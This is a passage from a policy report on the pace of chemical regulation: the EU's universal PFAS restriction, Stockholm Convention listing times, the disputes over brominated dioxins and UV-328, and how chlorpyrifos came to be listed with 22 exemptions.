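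The process from the registered intention to the Commission's draft is supposed to take a little over two years. Ordinary restrictions take longer, and the PFAS restriction has taken more than five years without reaching a draft.

### The universal PFAS restriction, 2020 to 2026

Governments pushed for the restriction. The auditors recount that in 2019 the Council asked the Commission for a plan to eliminate all non-essential uses of PFAS. In May 2020, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway announced that they would prepare a joint restriction and asked companies for evidence. That October, the Commission committed to phasing out PFAS except where their use is essential. The five countries registered their intention with ECHA in July 2021 and submitted the dossier in January 2023.

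They defined the group by chemical structure. With a few exceptions for substances that degrade fully, it covers anything that contains at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified type, so a newly invented PFAS would already be covered. Estimates of the group's size can therefore differ widely without affecting the law. The law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number of substances at around 14,000, against the auditors' 10,000.

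Nobody has toxicity data on most PFAS, so the five countries relied mainly on a property the group shares, which is that the substances or their breakdown products persist. If a substance hardly degrades and its use continues, the amount in the environment keeps rising, and cleaning it up later may be impossible. RAC accepted much of this reasoning. According to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026), RAC treats PFAS as substances with no safe threshold, so any release counts as potentially harmful. Regulators can then use emissions as a proxy for risk and do not have to prove harm separately for thousands of substances.

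Companies and other interested parties could comment on the dossier from 22 March to 25 September 2023. They sent more than 5,600 comments, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). The five countries had assessed 14 sectors in detail, and they added eight more because of the comments and the committees' evaluation. They finished the updated dossier in June 2025, 21 months after the consultation closed.

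RAC adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026, and SEAC agreed a draft eight days later. After another 60 days of public comment, SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. *Universal PFAS Restriction*, by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years by that point, and notes that the five authorities had gathered evidence for more than a year before it began.

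According to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026), the fullest press account of the outcome, both ECHA committees conclude that existing rules do not control PFAS emissions and their risks. SEAC supports a ban with exceptions for particular uses where justified. ECHA is to send both opinions to the Commission before the end of the year.

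Press reports differ on what to expect in 2027. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that new EU legislation is expected early that year. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that only the proposal will arrive in 2027, which fits the procedure better. The auditors want the Commission to speed up the process leading to a decision, with 2027 as their target date.

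Even a decision in 2027 would be quick by recent standards. The Commission took 33 months to adopt a restriction on PFHxA, another PFAS, after the committees finished their work in December 2021. It took more than two years to adopt one on PFAS in firefighting foams. A similar delay here would mean adoption in 2029. The five countries also proposed an 18-month transition period before the general ban applies. If the Commission keeps it, the ban would take effect in mid-2029 if adopted at the end of 2027, and in late 2030 or early 2031 if adopted after a delay like the other two.

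### Which exemptions industry sought and got

In the BPA cases, the industry disputed whether one substance belonged on a list, but because the PFAS restriction covers a large group of substances, much of the argument has been over which uses should continue and for how long.

The January 2023 dossier already contained many exceptions. Where the five countries thought alternatives needed more time, they proposed an extra five or 12 years after the transition period. Membranes for hydrogen fuel cells got five years, for instance, and implantable medical devices got 12. The active ingredients of medicines, pesticides and biocides were exempt without a time limit because other EU laws regulate them. The proposal also left out firefighting foams because the EU dealt with them in a separate restriction, which the Commission adopted in October 2025 (AIHA, 2026).

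Many companies wanted more than this. Makers of fluoropolymers, the large PFAS molecules in non-stick coatings, seals and cables, asked for the whole class to be exempted. They argued that these molecules are too big to enter living cells and do not dissolve in water. Chip makers said they had no substitutes for many manufacturing steps and that 12 years might not be enough. Producers of refrigerant gases pointed out that the EU already has a separate law on fluorinated gases.

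The fluoropolymer makers have a reasonable point about the finished material, but factories making fluoropolymers have used and released smaller PFAS, including PFOA and GenX, and disposal can cause further emissions. The five countries therefore refused a blanket exemption in 2023. In the updated dossier, they considered a third option for some sectors, including electronics and PFAS manufacturing, which would allow use to continue if companies kept emissions low.

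The committees have also made some concessions to industry. RAC would prefer a full ban on scientific grounds, while SEAC favours one with use-specific exceptions, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*. But RAC wants conditions on any exception, which CMS says include a PFAS management plan for each site, labels for consumers and reports of emissions to ECHA. An exempt company would have to collect much of the exposure data that regulators lacked when they started.

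Industry has thus won the principle of exceptions by use, but the final list is still open. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) points out that the Commission's regulation will define the exemptions and transition periods. It also reports that in March 2026 SEAC could not yet judge whether a ban was proportionate in some sectors, because the evaluation had not gone far enough. To let the committees finish in 2026, ECHA had decided in August 2025 that they would not individually evaluate the eight late sectors, which include military equipment, seals and medical packaging. The Commission will have to decide on those sectors with less expert advice than it has on the other 14.

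Lobbying will therefore continue. Environmental groups want few exceptions, all with strict time limits (EEB, *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”*, 2026). Πιτσιλλούδης reported for the Cyprus News Agency in June that the Commission was considering a ban in consumer products and a gradual phase-out in industry where alternatives are available (*Η Κομισιόν εξετάζει νέους περιορισμούς για τα «αιώνια χημικά»*, 2026).

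### The restrictions roadmap and the stalled reform of REACH

The Commission had planned to make group listings routine. In April 2022 it published a Restrictions Roadmap, a public list of planned restrictions, many of them for whole families of chemicals such as flame retardants, bisphenols and PFAS. It issued a revised version in summer 2026. According to the Commission's count, reported in the trade magazine Chemistry & Industry, the EU has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, covering hundreds of substances, and six more are in the final stages. The Commission cautions that an entry on the roadmap does not guarantee a restriction.

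A review by two environmental groups, ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau, was much bleaker, finding that nearly two thirds of the original roadmap's 22 files were effectively frozen. The two counts are compatible because the Commission has been finishing old files faster than it has been starting new ones. Several of the restrictions adopted since 2022 were already well advanced when the roadmap appeared. The restriction on microplastics, for example, was proposed in January 2019.

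At least one planned group has also become smaller. The 2022 roadmap had an entry for "PVC and its additives". The revised version replaces it with follow-up work that currently seems to focus on two groups of additives, certain phthalates and organotins, according to *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026). The article relays a statement by VinylPlus, a PVC industry group that had asked for the broad entry to be removed. VinylPlus says regulators should concentrate on substances for which someone has demonstrated a specific need. This is reasonable if the unlisted additives are safe, but it also lets manufacturers replace a restricted substance with an unlisted one, as happened when GenX replaced PFOA.

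The reform of REACH was supposed to make the procedure faster. In 2020 the Commission promised to revise the regulation by the end of 2022. One of its main ideas was to extend the "generic approach to risk management", under which the EU could ban the most harmful classes of chemical from consumer products without a full risk assessment of each use. This would have shifted the evidence required for many restrictions from risk towards hazard.

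The Commission missed that date and later planned a proposal for the end of 2025. In September 2025 its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave a negative opinion on the impact assessment. *Chemistry & Industry* sums up the current position in a headline that Europe "steps back from major revisions". The auditors still want the Commission to streamline its chemicals procedures by 2029 to speed up action on harmful PFAS. For now the Commission is handling the largest group listing it has ever attempted with a procedure designed mainly for single substances.

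### Is a group listing worth the delay?

Restricting PFAS as a group is clearly faster per substance than restricting them one at a time. If the Commission adopts the PFAS restriction in 2029, the procedure will have taken about eight years from the registered intention, against an average of five for a single PFAS. The three extra years are worth it because the restriction would cover thousands of substances at once, including ones that nobody has made yet. A group listing also removes the incentive to look for the most similar unlisted substance, which would save regulators from repeating the GenX episode many times.

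The delay harms people who are exposed to PFAS in the meantime. The auditors found that nobody has started another procedure to restrict PFAS at EU level since the five countries submitted their proposal. The universal proposal is a plausible cause, although the auditors do not say so, since a government has little reason to spend staff time on one PFAS while a ban on all of them is pending. *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’* (Huppe, 2026) cites existing estimates that PFAS exposure in Europe leads to health costs of €52 billion to €84 billion a year. A faster ban would avoid only part of these costs, because much of the exposure comes from pollution already in soil and water.

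Some governments have acted without waiting for the EU restriction. A French member of parliament proposed a national ban in February 2024, and since January 2026 France has banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing. This ordinary act of parliament took effect in under two years, while the EU's supposedly quicker route of amending an annex was still at the committee stage. The French law is much narrower, though, and it too involved concessions. Legislators removed frying pans from the bill after the company that makes Tefal protested.

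The number of objections depends more on how many uses a listing affects than on how many substances it names. A ban on one obscure PFAS might trouble a handful of companies, whereas a ban on the whole family affects hospitals, chip factories, armies and raincoat makers, all of which can submit evidence that regulators have to review. The same problem could arise with AI. A list of individual models would be out of date as soon as developers released successors, so it makes sense to list whole categories, as the EU AI Act does with high-risk uses. But a broad category such as hiring covers many kinds of companies with different reasons to want an exception.

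Regulators can limit this problem by covering the whole family in only one use. Under the firefighting foam restriction, a manufacturer cannot escape by switching to a different PFAS, but only the makers and users of foam had much reason to object. ECHA submitted the foam proposal in January 2022, a year before the universal one, and its committees finished in 17 months, compared with 46 for the universal proposal. Most of the remaining time on foams, more than two years, passed at the Commission, where the narrower scope evidently did not speed things up much.

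## The Stockholm Convention and its record of years to listing

A chemical usually joins the Stockholm Convention's lists four years after a government nominates it, and most of that time is spent waiting for scheduled meetings. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of member states that makes the final decision, has added 25 chemicals since 2009, 21 of them at the first meeting the calendar allowed. The time from nomination to listing is therefore quite predictable, but it doesn't include the years before anyone nominates a chemical.

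### From nomination to recommendation

The Convention covers persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people use them. Any party can nominate a chemical for listing, and the POPs Review Committee (POPRC), a group of 31 experts designated by governments, reviews the nomination. Africa and Asia and the Pacific have eight seats each, Western Europe and similar states have seven, Latin America and the Caribbean have five, and Central and Eastern Europe has three (Guardans, 2024).

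The committee meets once a year and reviews a chemical in three stages, with a separate annex listing the evidence required at each stage. It first screens the nomination against the criteria in Annex D.

| Criterion | Numerical test | Other evidence that can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over 2 months in water, or over 6 months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is persistent enough to justify a review |
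| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species over 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log K<sub>ow</sub> over 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over 2 days, for chemicals that travel mainly by air | Measurements far from any source, or monitoring data that show transport by air, water or migratory species |
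| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate potential harm |

(K<sub>ow</sub> compares how readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, and in water. A log K<sub>ow</sub> of 5 means that it prefers octanol by 100,000 to one.)

The right-hand column makes the numbers less strict than they look, and the Convention requires the committee to apply the criteria flexibly. The evidence can also be thin. Guardans notes that only one study had found dicofol, a pesticide, in the Arctic. Dicofol passed screening and is now on the list.

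The committee next prepares a risk profile under Annex E. It decides whether long-range transport of the chemical is likely to cause significant harm to people or the environment, so that global action is warranted. If so, the committee writes a risk management evaluation under Annex F, which considers alternatives, costs and possible control measures. It then recommends listing the chemical in one or more of three annexes: Annex A for elimination, Annex B for restriction, and Annex C for unintentional by-products. It can also recommend specific exemptions.

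### From the vote to a binding duty

Parties have a year to opt out of a listing before it binds them, and some are bound only if they opt in. Under Article 22, the year starts when the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties of the listing.

The one-year period starts at the notification, not the vote, so any delay in sending the notification lengthens the effect lag, the time from the vote to the binding date. The notification came less than four months after the 2009 vote but more than nine months after the 2023 vote. The effect lag has ranged from about 15 to 22 months.

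Listings can take far longer to take effect in opt-in countries. India's cabinet approved ratification of seven listed chemicals in October 2020, five of which the COP had listed in 2009. Countries also need to change their own laws. In 2026 the UK government was still consulting on draft legislation to prohibit five POPs, according to its page on *Amendments to the Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs) Regulation 2026*. Two of them, UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus, had been on the treaty's list since May 2023.

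### The minimum time without any dispute

The committee meets once a year, in the autumn, and each stage normally takes one meeting. The COP meets every two years, usually in the spring of odd-numbered years, so the time to listing depends on the year of nomination even if everybody agrees at every stage.

| Step | Nominated in spring 2026 | Nominated in spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
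| Risk profile | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Risk management evaluation | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| COP decision | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Binding on most parties | 2030 | 2032 |
| Minimum procedural lag | 3 years | 4 years |

An odd-year nomination takes a year longer, but it has a spare committee meeting, in autumn 2030 in this example, so the committee can defer one decision without missing the COP. An even-year nomination has no spare meeting, so a single deferral delays listing by two years.

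This matters for proposals to give the committee more time, because an extra year would not delay listing for a chemical nominated in an odd year that has met no earlier delay. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, has pointed to the benefits of spending two years on the Annex F stage for some chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), a report by a service that covers UN environmental talks. Aerospace manufacturers told the same meeting that the stage was too short for them to trace chemicals through their supply chains.

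### The 25 chemicals listed since 2009

The treaty began with 12 POPs that governments agreed on in 2001. The table covers everything the COP has added through the committee's procedure. Where the third column gives two years, the committee finished its evaluation in the first and did further work on the recommendation in the second.

| Chemical | Nominated | Recommended | Listed | Binding | Years from nomination to listing |
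|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlordecone | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 4 |
| Hexabromobiphenyl | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 4 |
| Lindane | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 4 |
| Commercial pentaBDE | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 4 |
| PFOS | 2005 | 2007–08 | 2009 | 2010 | 4 |
| Alpha-HCH | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 3 |
| Beta-HCH | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 3 |
| Commercial octaBDE | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 3 |
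| Pentachlorobenzene | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 3 |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 4 |
| HBCDD | 2008 | 2011–12 | 2013 | 2014 | 5 |
| Hexachlorobutadiene | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 4 |
| Chlorinated naphthalenes | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 4 |
| Pentachlorophenol | 2011 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 4 |
| DecaBDE | 2013 | 2015–16 | 2017 | 2018 | 4 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 11 |
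| Dicofol | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 6 |
| PFOA | 2015 | 2017–18 | 2019 | 2020 | 4 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 5 |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 4 |
| Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 4 |
| UV-328 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 3 |
| Chlorpyrifos | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 4 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2021 | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 | 4 |
| Long-chain PFCAs | 2021 | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 | 4 |

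CIRS Group's *UK Launches Consultation on Revised Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs) Regulations* gives a UK start date of 16 December 2026 for two of the newest entries, the chlorinated paraffins and the PFCAs. The table uses the same year for chlorpyrifos because listings from the same COP normally take effect together.

The procedural lag was three years for five chemicals, four years for 16, five years for two, six years for one and 11 years for one. Across all 25 chemicals, the median is four years and the mean is 4.2. Counting to the binding date instead gives a median of five years and a range of four to 12. These figures are based on whole calendar years, so any single lag could be off by some months.

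Only four chemicals missed the first COP they could have reached. The pandemic delayed PFHxS because the parties postponed their 2021 listing decisions until June 2022. HBCDD was delayed two years because the committee did not screen it until the year after Norway nominated it. The committee delayed dicofol and the short-chain chlorinated paraffins by deferring decisions on them.

The committee deferred the risk profiles of two other chemicals, Dechlorane Plus and chlorpyrifos, by one meeting each over the evidence of adverse effects. Both still reached the COP on time because they were nominated in odd years and so had a spare year.

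### What the median leaves out

The table includes only chemicals that have been listed. Three nominations are pending: the brominated dioxins, which Switzerland proposed in 2024, and two flame retardants, DBDPE and TBPH, which came before the committee in September 2026. If the dioxins take five years or more, the median will stay at four, because so many chemicals share that value. A slow case would affect the mean and the upper end of the range more.

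Chemicals that nobody has nominated are a bigger omission. In 2012, Martin Scheringer and others screened about 93,000 industrial chemicals against the Convention's criteria and found roughly 500 that appeared to meet all of them. The COP had added ten chemicals to the treaty by then. Many of the 500 may have had little commercial importance, and the screening relied largely on estimated properties. But a chemical in that group could have stayed on the market for decades without affecting the treaty's procedural lag.

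DBDPE shows how long it can take before a chemical is even proposed for listing. Swedish researchers reported in 2004 that they had found it in sewage sludge and sediment. Manufacturers use it to replace decaBDE, and ChemRadar, a trade information service, reports that global production has risen sharply in recent years. The COP listed decaBDE in 2017. Norway's proposal to list DBDPE reached the committee nine years later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. If nothing goes wrong, the COP could list DBDPE in 2029 and the listing could bind most parties in 2030. The listing would then come only three years after the proposal, but 25 years after researchers reported the chemical in the environment.

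### Where the filtering happens

The COP has never turned down a chemical that the committee recommended. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 22 listings from 22 recommendations before three more chemicals were listed in May 2025, so the record should now be 25 out of 25. The committee also rarely rejects chemicals, and the Bulletin's history of its first 21 meetings includes several deferrals but no final rejection.

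Most of the selection therefore happens before the procedure starts, when governments decide what to nominate. European countries and Canada have made all but three of the nominations, and those three came from Mexico and concerned lindane and its by-products. A nomination takes a lot of work, and the nominating country often helps with the later documents. Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads”*, say that parties check a chemical's properties, production volume and general relevance before they commit themselves. This is sensible, but it means a perfect approval record partly reflects which cases governments thought they could win.

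Exemptions are the other filter. In 2025 the COP accepted all three recommended chemicals and then allowed more uses of them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the committee either had not known about most of these uses or had considered them and found an exemption unnecessary. Seppälä explained that some countries had looked into their own uses only after the committee finished, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. IPEN, an international network of campaign groups, complained that parties had added exemptions "just in case".

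Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, observed that it is easier to collect data on a chemical once companies have a legal duty to disclose it or comply with rules on it. Before the listing, a government may not know whether its factories use the chemical, so the cautious choice is to ask for an exemption. The EU's Candidate List deals with this problem by making companies disclose first, but the Convention has no information-only stage.

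However, listings do not always come with exemptions. The COP listed PFHxS for elimination without any, as the campaign group Arnika reports in *BRS Conventions Take Steps for Global Protections from Toxic Chemicals*. The 25-out-of-25 record is good evidence that governments accept the committee's findings about danger, but much weaker evidence that they accept its view of which uses should stop.

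### The dispute over brominated dioxins

The most recent delay concerns a group of by-products that form when people burn or recycle waste, make brominated flame retardants or process plastics. They are closely related to the chlorinated dioxins and furans, which were among the treaty's original 12 POPs, but they contain bromine, or both bromine and chlorine. Switzerland proposed them for Annex C, and in September 2024 the committee agreed that they met the screening criteria (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, 2024).

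The group includes 210 versions with bromine alone and 4,600 with both bromine and chlorine, according to the UK government's copy of the first *Draft risk profile*. Nobody has tested most of these versions, which chemists call congeners. They differ in the number (one to eight) and position of their bromine or chlorine atoms.

To fill the gaps, the drafters used read-across, inferring the toxicity of an untested molecule from that of similar molecules. Chlorinated dioxins do much of their damage by binding to a receptor in cells. An Austrian observer told the 2025 meeting that brominated dioxins bind to the same receptor, which gives scientists a reason besides similar structure to expect similar effects. The inference is weaker for a congener that behaves differently in the body or breaks down before it can do harm.

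Even the draft's supporters did not think all the congeners were equally bad. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the risk profile, said that congeners with four to eight bromine or chlorine atoms definitely met the persistence criterion, those with two or three probably did, and those with only one bromine atom probably did not. A US observer suggested limiting the scope to congeners with four or more such atoms.

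Members then disagreed about whether the chemicals reach remote places in amounts that matter and whether they harm people there. Buser relied on transport through the air and on plastic debris. Xiao called the evidence of transport indirect, said that local sources had to be ruled out, and pointed to the lack of studies on cancer in humans. Amit Raj, the Indian member, cited papers that call for more research, but they were not in the draft and other members had not reviewed them. Hassan Azhar of the Maldives also objected.

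Most members who spoke thought there was enough evidence. *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), from the treaty's BRS Secretariat, cites detections in northern Finland and over remote oceans, at concentrations similar to those of other dioxins. IPEN told the committee that some young children's intake from food may already exceed the tolerable level. Seppälä pointed out that the treaty requires harm to either health or the environment, so doubts about human cancer should not be decisive if the environmental evidence is sound.

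Under Article 8 of the Convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from proceeding, but the article does not specify how much certainty is enough. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia wanted the objectors to produce evidence against the findings, while Xiao replied that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to proceed. Both positions are compatible with the wording, because a member who says the evidence is too weak to show likely harm is not, strictly, demanding full certainty.

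Xiao also objected on practical grounds that measures against the listed dioxins already reduce the brominated ones, and that monitoring the brominated ones separately would be expensive for little benefit. These points may be true, but they concern costs and control measures, which the committee is supposed to consider at the next stage.

The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, proposed adopting the profile while members gathered more information on the disputed points. Fifteen members backed this, but Raj and Xiao did not. The Convention allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and the committee had used votes to move endosulfan forward. With 30 members present, Dawson would have needed 20 votes if everyone took part, so the proposal might have failed. The committee deferred the decision for a year.

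Because Switzerland had nominated the group in an even year, the deferral at one meeting will delay listing by two years. Without it, the COP could have listed the chemicals in 2027. The next COP after that is in 2029.

The committee had a revised profile on its agenda for September 2026. In late November, the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* page still showed the agenda but not the decision. If the committee adopted the profile, it can finish the next stage in 2027. If it deferred again, it can adopt the profile in 2027 and finish the next stage in 2028. Either way, the listing could go to the COP in 2029, and only a further deferral would push it to 2031.

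Narrowing the scope might have avoided much of this. Listing only some PFAS invites companies to switch to the others. Companies don't choose which brominated dioxins a waste fire produces, so listing only the best-documented congeners would have had less of a downside. Two members said that everyone in the private negotiations had accepted that some congeners met all the criteria. The revised draft still covers both the brominated and the mixed groups, according to the UK government's *Further background information revised draft risk profile*.

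### Are some nominations questionable?

Some scientists who support the treaty think the committee is already too willing to accept weak cases. In *The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads* (2024), the environmental chemists Frank Wania and Michael McLachlan argue that questionable nominations and poor compliance threaten the treaty's acceptance. They worry that screening has lost its purpose because so many chemicals can now pass it, and that a surge of listings could be more than countries can implement.

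Wania and McLachlan's main example is UV-328, an additive that protects plastic from sunlight. Part of the case for listing it was that it travels across oceans inside plastic debris and enters seabirds that swallow the pieces. They object that one could say the same of any chemical in floating plastic. They also argue that the assessment relied on an unusually high measurement in birds when it should have used the median, and that the plastic might have come from fishing gear used nearby.

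Scheringer and colleagues reply that transport in debris is not enough to qualify a chemical for listing, because it must also be persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. Ordinary phthalates also travel in plastic, but they break down too readily to qualify. They say UV-328 meets all four criteria, including long-range transport, even without counting transport in debris. They cite a newer study that found UV-328 in plastic pellets on remote beaches, and those pellets come from coastal industry, not fishing boats.

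The reply is persuasive on these points. The Convention's text allows for transport by water, and water plainly carries floating plastic. The reply is less complete on the bird measurements. Scheringer and colleagues argue that high values are what matter, since birds that swallow many plastic pieces accumulate the additive and others may accumulate none. High values do show that the chemical reaches and can build up in remote wildlife. But the risk profile has to establish that significant harm is likely, and it also helps to know how many birds are heavily contaminated and what happens to them.

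The two sides also disagree about the purpose of screening. Wania and McLachlan want it to exclude more chemicals, whereas Scheringer and colleagues see it as a basis for the fuller assessment that follows, so they do not consider a high pass rate a sign of failure. They argue that if countries cannot keep up with new listings, the remedy is to strengthen implementation and leave governments free to nominate chemicals.

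The feared surge in nominations has not happened so far. Governments made 25 successful nominations between 2005 and 2021, about one and a half a year, and only three nominations from 2022 to 2026. The concern about capacity is better founded, because recent listings cover large families of chemicals in complicated supply chains. One listing can give a customs office or a small manufacturer more work than several of the old pesticides did, and the number of listings per year does not measure that work.

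## Chlorpyrifos, asbestos and the power to object

On 2 May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to ban chlorpyrifos, a widely used farm insecticide, with exemptions for 22 uses. Six days later, mostly the same governments failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty that requires countries trading in a dangerous chemical to exchange information and respect each other's import decisions, but doesn't ban the chemical. This milder measure failed largely because a single government can block a Rotterdam listing.

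### Four years of argument over chlorpyrifos

The US company Dow began selling chlorpyrifos in 1965. It kills insects by disabling an enzyme that nerves need, and studies in animals and people suggest that it can harm a developing brain at doses too low to disable the enzyme. US regulators ended most household uses in 2000, and the EU ended farm use in 2020, but use grew elsewhere. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile for chlorpyrifos* (2023) cites a Chinese industry estimate that worldwide use rose from about 10,000 tonnes a year before 2007 to about 50,000. India made 24,000 tonnes in 2021 and exported half.

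The EU nominated chlorpyrifos for listing under the Stockholm Convention in June 2021. The recognition lag was 21 years, counting from the US restrictions, but those restrictions dealt with household exposure, and a Stockholm nomination also requires evidence that the chemical travels far.

Indian industry and the Indian committee member, Ved Prakash Mishra, objected from the start. At the screening meeting in January 2022, Mishra said that chlorpyrifos did not cause cancer, that its concentrations were low and that some of the studies had not been peer reviewed. A representative of Gharda Chemicals, speaking for the Indian pesticide makers' association PMFAI, called the idea that chlorpyrifos vapour reaches distant places an unproven hypothesis, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Environment Programme’s proposal to list chlorpyrifos as POP* (2022). The committee nevertheless agreed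 that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria.

That September, the objectors prevented agreement on the next stage. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) records that Mishra pointed to a half-life in air of only 14 hours, and that Salah Soliman, the Egyptian member, considered the amounts in remote regions too small to matter. Observers from the United States, Russia and CropLife International, a pesticide industry association, also doubted the evidence. The committee agreed that chlorpyrifos was toxic, but did not agree that enough of it reached remote regions to do significant harm there.

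An Austrian observer wondered what further information would change anyone's mind. A health board from Arctic Quebec asked committee members not to wait until Inuit people fell ill. The committee deferred the decision by a year, but this did not delay the final vote.

The objectors were right that chlorpyrifos missed some of the Convention's numerical tests. The fourteen-hour figure is far below the two-day test for chemicals that travel by air. Most studies found concentrations in fish 1,000 to 2,000 times those in the water, below the threshold of 5,000, and computer models did not predict long-range transport. The case for listing depended on other kinds of evidence that the Convention allows. Researchers had found chlorpyrifos in Antarctic air, in lake sediment on the Tibetan plateau, and in caribou, seals and polar bears in the Arctic, where cold slows its breakdown.

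The committee accepted this case in October 2023. On transport, finding chlorpyrifos in a polar bear is more convincing than a model that predicts there should be none. The evidence of harm was weaker. Some of the animals had concentrations above a proposed EU safety standard, but most samples of lake and sea water from remote regions were below the standard for water.

### From 7 exemptions to 22

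After the committee accepted the risk profile, it debated which uses should continue. Caren Rauert, the German member who drafted the evaluation, told the September 2024 meeting that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos. Several members wanted no exemptions. An observer from China replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

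African members had a different complaint. The chair had said that each exemption needed a scientific basis and had cited China's written submissions as an example. John Mumbo of Kenya asked how countries without the capacity to prepare such submissions could supply them. Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone wanted an exemption for maize but was still waiting for details from the ministry at home. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon wanted one for cotton. Victorine Pinas of Suriname, who chaired the negotiating group, said that it had discussed both crops thoroughly and found the alternatives available and affordable. The committee left out both exemptions, and Aoudou warned that the COP could reopen the question.

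On the first day of the May 2025 Stockholm Convention meeting, India opposed listing chlorpyrifos, arguing that it had no alternatives and that a listing could threaten its food supply, according to Down To Earth's *India opposes inclusion of insecticide Chlorpyrifos at Stockholm Convention* (2025). Other developing countries, including Pakistan, Tunisia and Guyana, supported the listing.

PMFAI makes the fullest case against the ban in AgriBusiness Global's *India* (2025). The association says it led the opposition with the Indian government's support. It puts the cost of spraying a hectare once at $2.40 to $12 for chlorpyrifos and $7 to $72 for most alternatives. It also says insects are becoming resistant to newer products, so farmers need an older one to rotate with them. Finally, it argues that chlorpyrifos breaks down quickly in India's heat and that no Indian data show it travelling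 from India to the Arctic.

The arguments about cost and resistance are serious for a farmer with a small income. The argument about climate is weaker, because heat in an Indian field does not break down chlorpyrifos that has already reached a cold region. The treaty also does not require proof of which country a pollutant came from. PMFAI's members also had export sales to protect. Two months earlier, the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, had published a report on non-chemical alternatives, compiled partly from the Indian government's own advice to farmers.

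The negotiating group at the COP tried to shorten the list of exemptions but lengthened it. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's draft on 29 April had 14 exemptions for agriculture, 11 of them new. Other parties objected that countries with similar farming conditions had managed without chlorpyrifos. The group removed only one crop from the draft list, sugar beet, and added cacao, pineapple, rapeseed and soya. UNEP's *Draft decision* (2025), dated 30 April, contained all 22 entries.

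| Stage | Crops | Other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's recommendation, September 2024 | Rice, citrus, peanuts, sugarcane | Locusts, cattle ticks, wood in building foundations | 7 |
| COP's decision, May 2025 | The same four, plus barley, cabbage, cacao, chickpea, cotton, eggplant, maize, onion, pineapple, rapeseed, sorghum, soya, teff and wheat | The same three, plus leaf-cutting ants | 22 |

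The total understates the change, because each crop entry names the pests that farmers may spray against. The sugarcane entry originally covered beetles and now also covers termites, grubs and two kinds of borer. The soya entry names ten pests.

A country must register to use one of these exemptions. They last for five years after the listing takes effect, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) dates the formal notification to 16 December 2025, so the ban binds most parties from 16 December 2026 and the exemptions should end in December 2031. The procedural lag for chlorpyrifos was four years, but farmers in a registered country may legally spray maize with it until ten and a half years after the nomination.

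That end date could be postponed too. The exemption for firefighting foams containing PFOA was due to expire in 2026, but at the same meeting the COP gave South Korea four more years to use them.

### Why the Rotterdam Convention could not list it

The Rotterdam Convention helps governments, especially those with few chemical experts, decide which chemicals to let into their countries. When governments in two regions have restricted a chemical, the convention's review committee can recommend it for Annex III. Each party then states whether it accepts imports, and exporting countries must respect the answer. Countries may continue to make, use or import the chemical.

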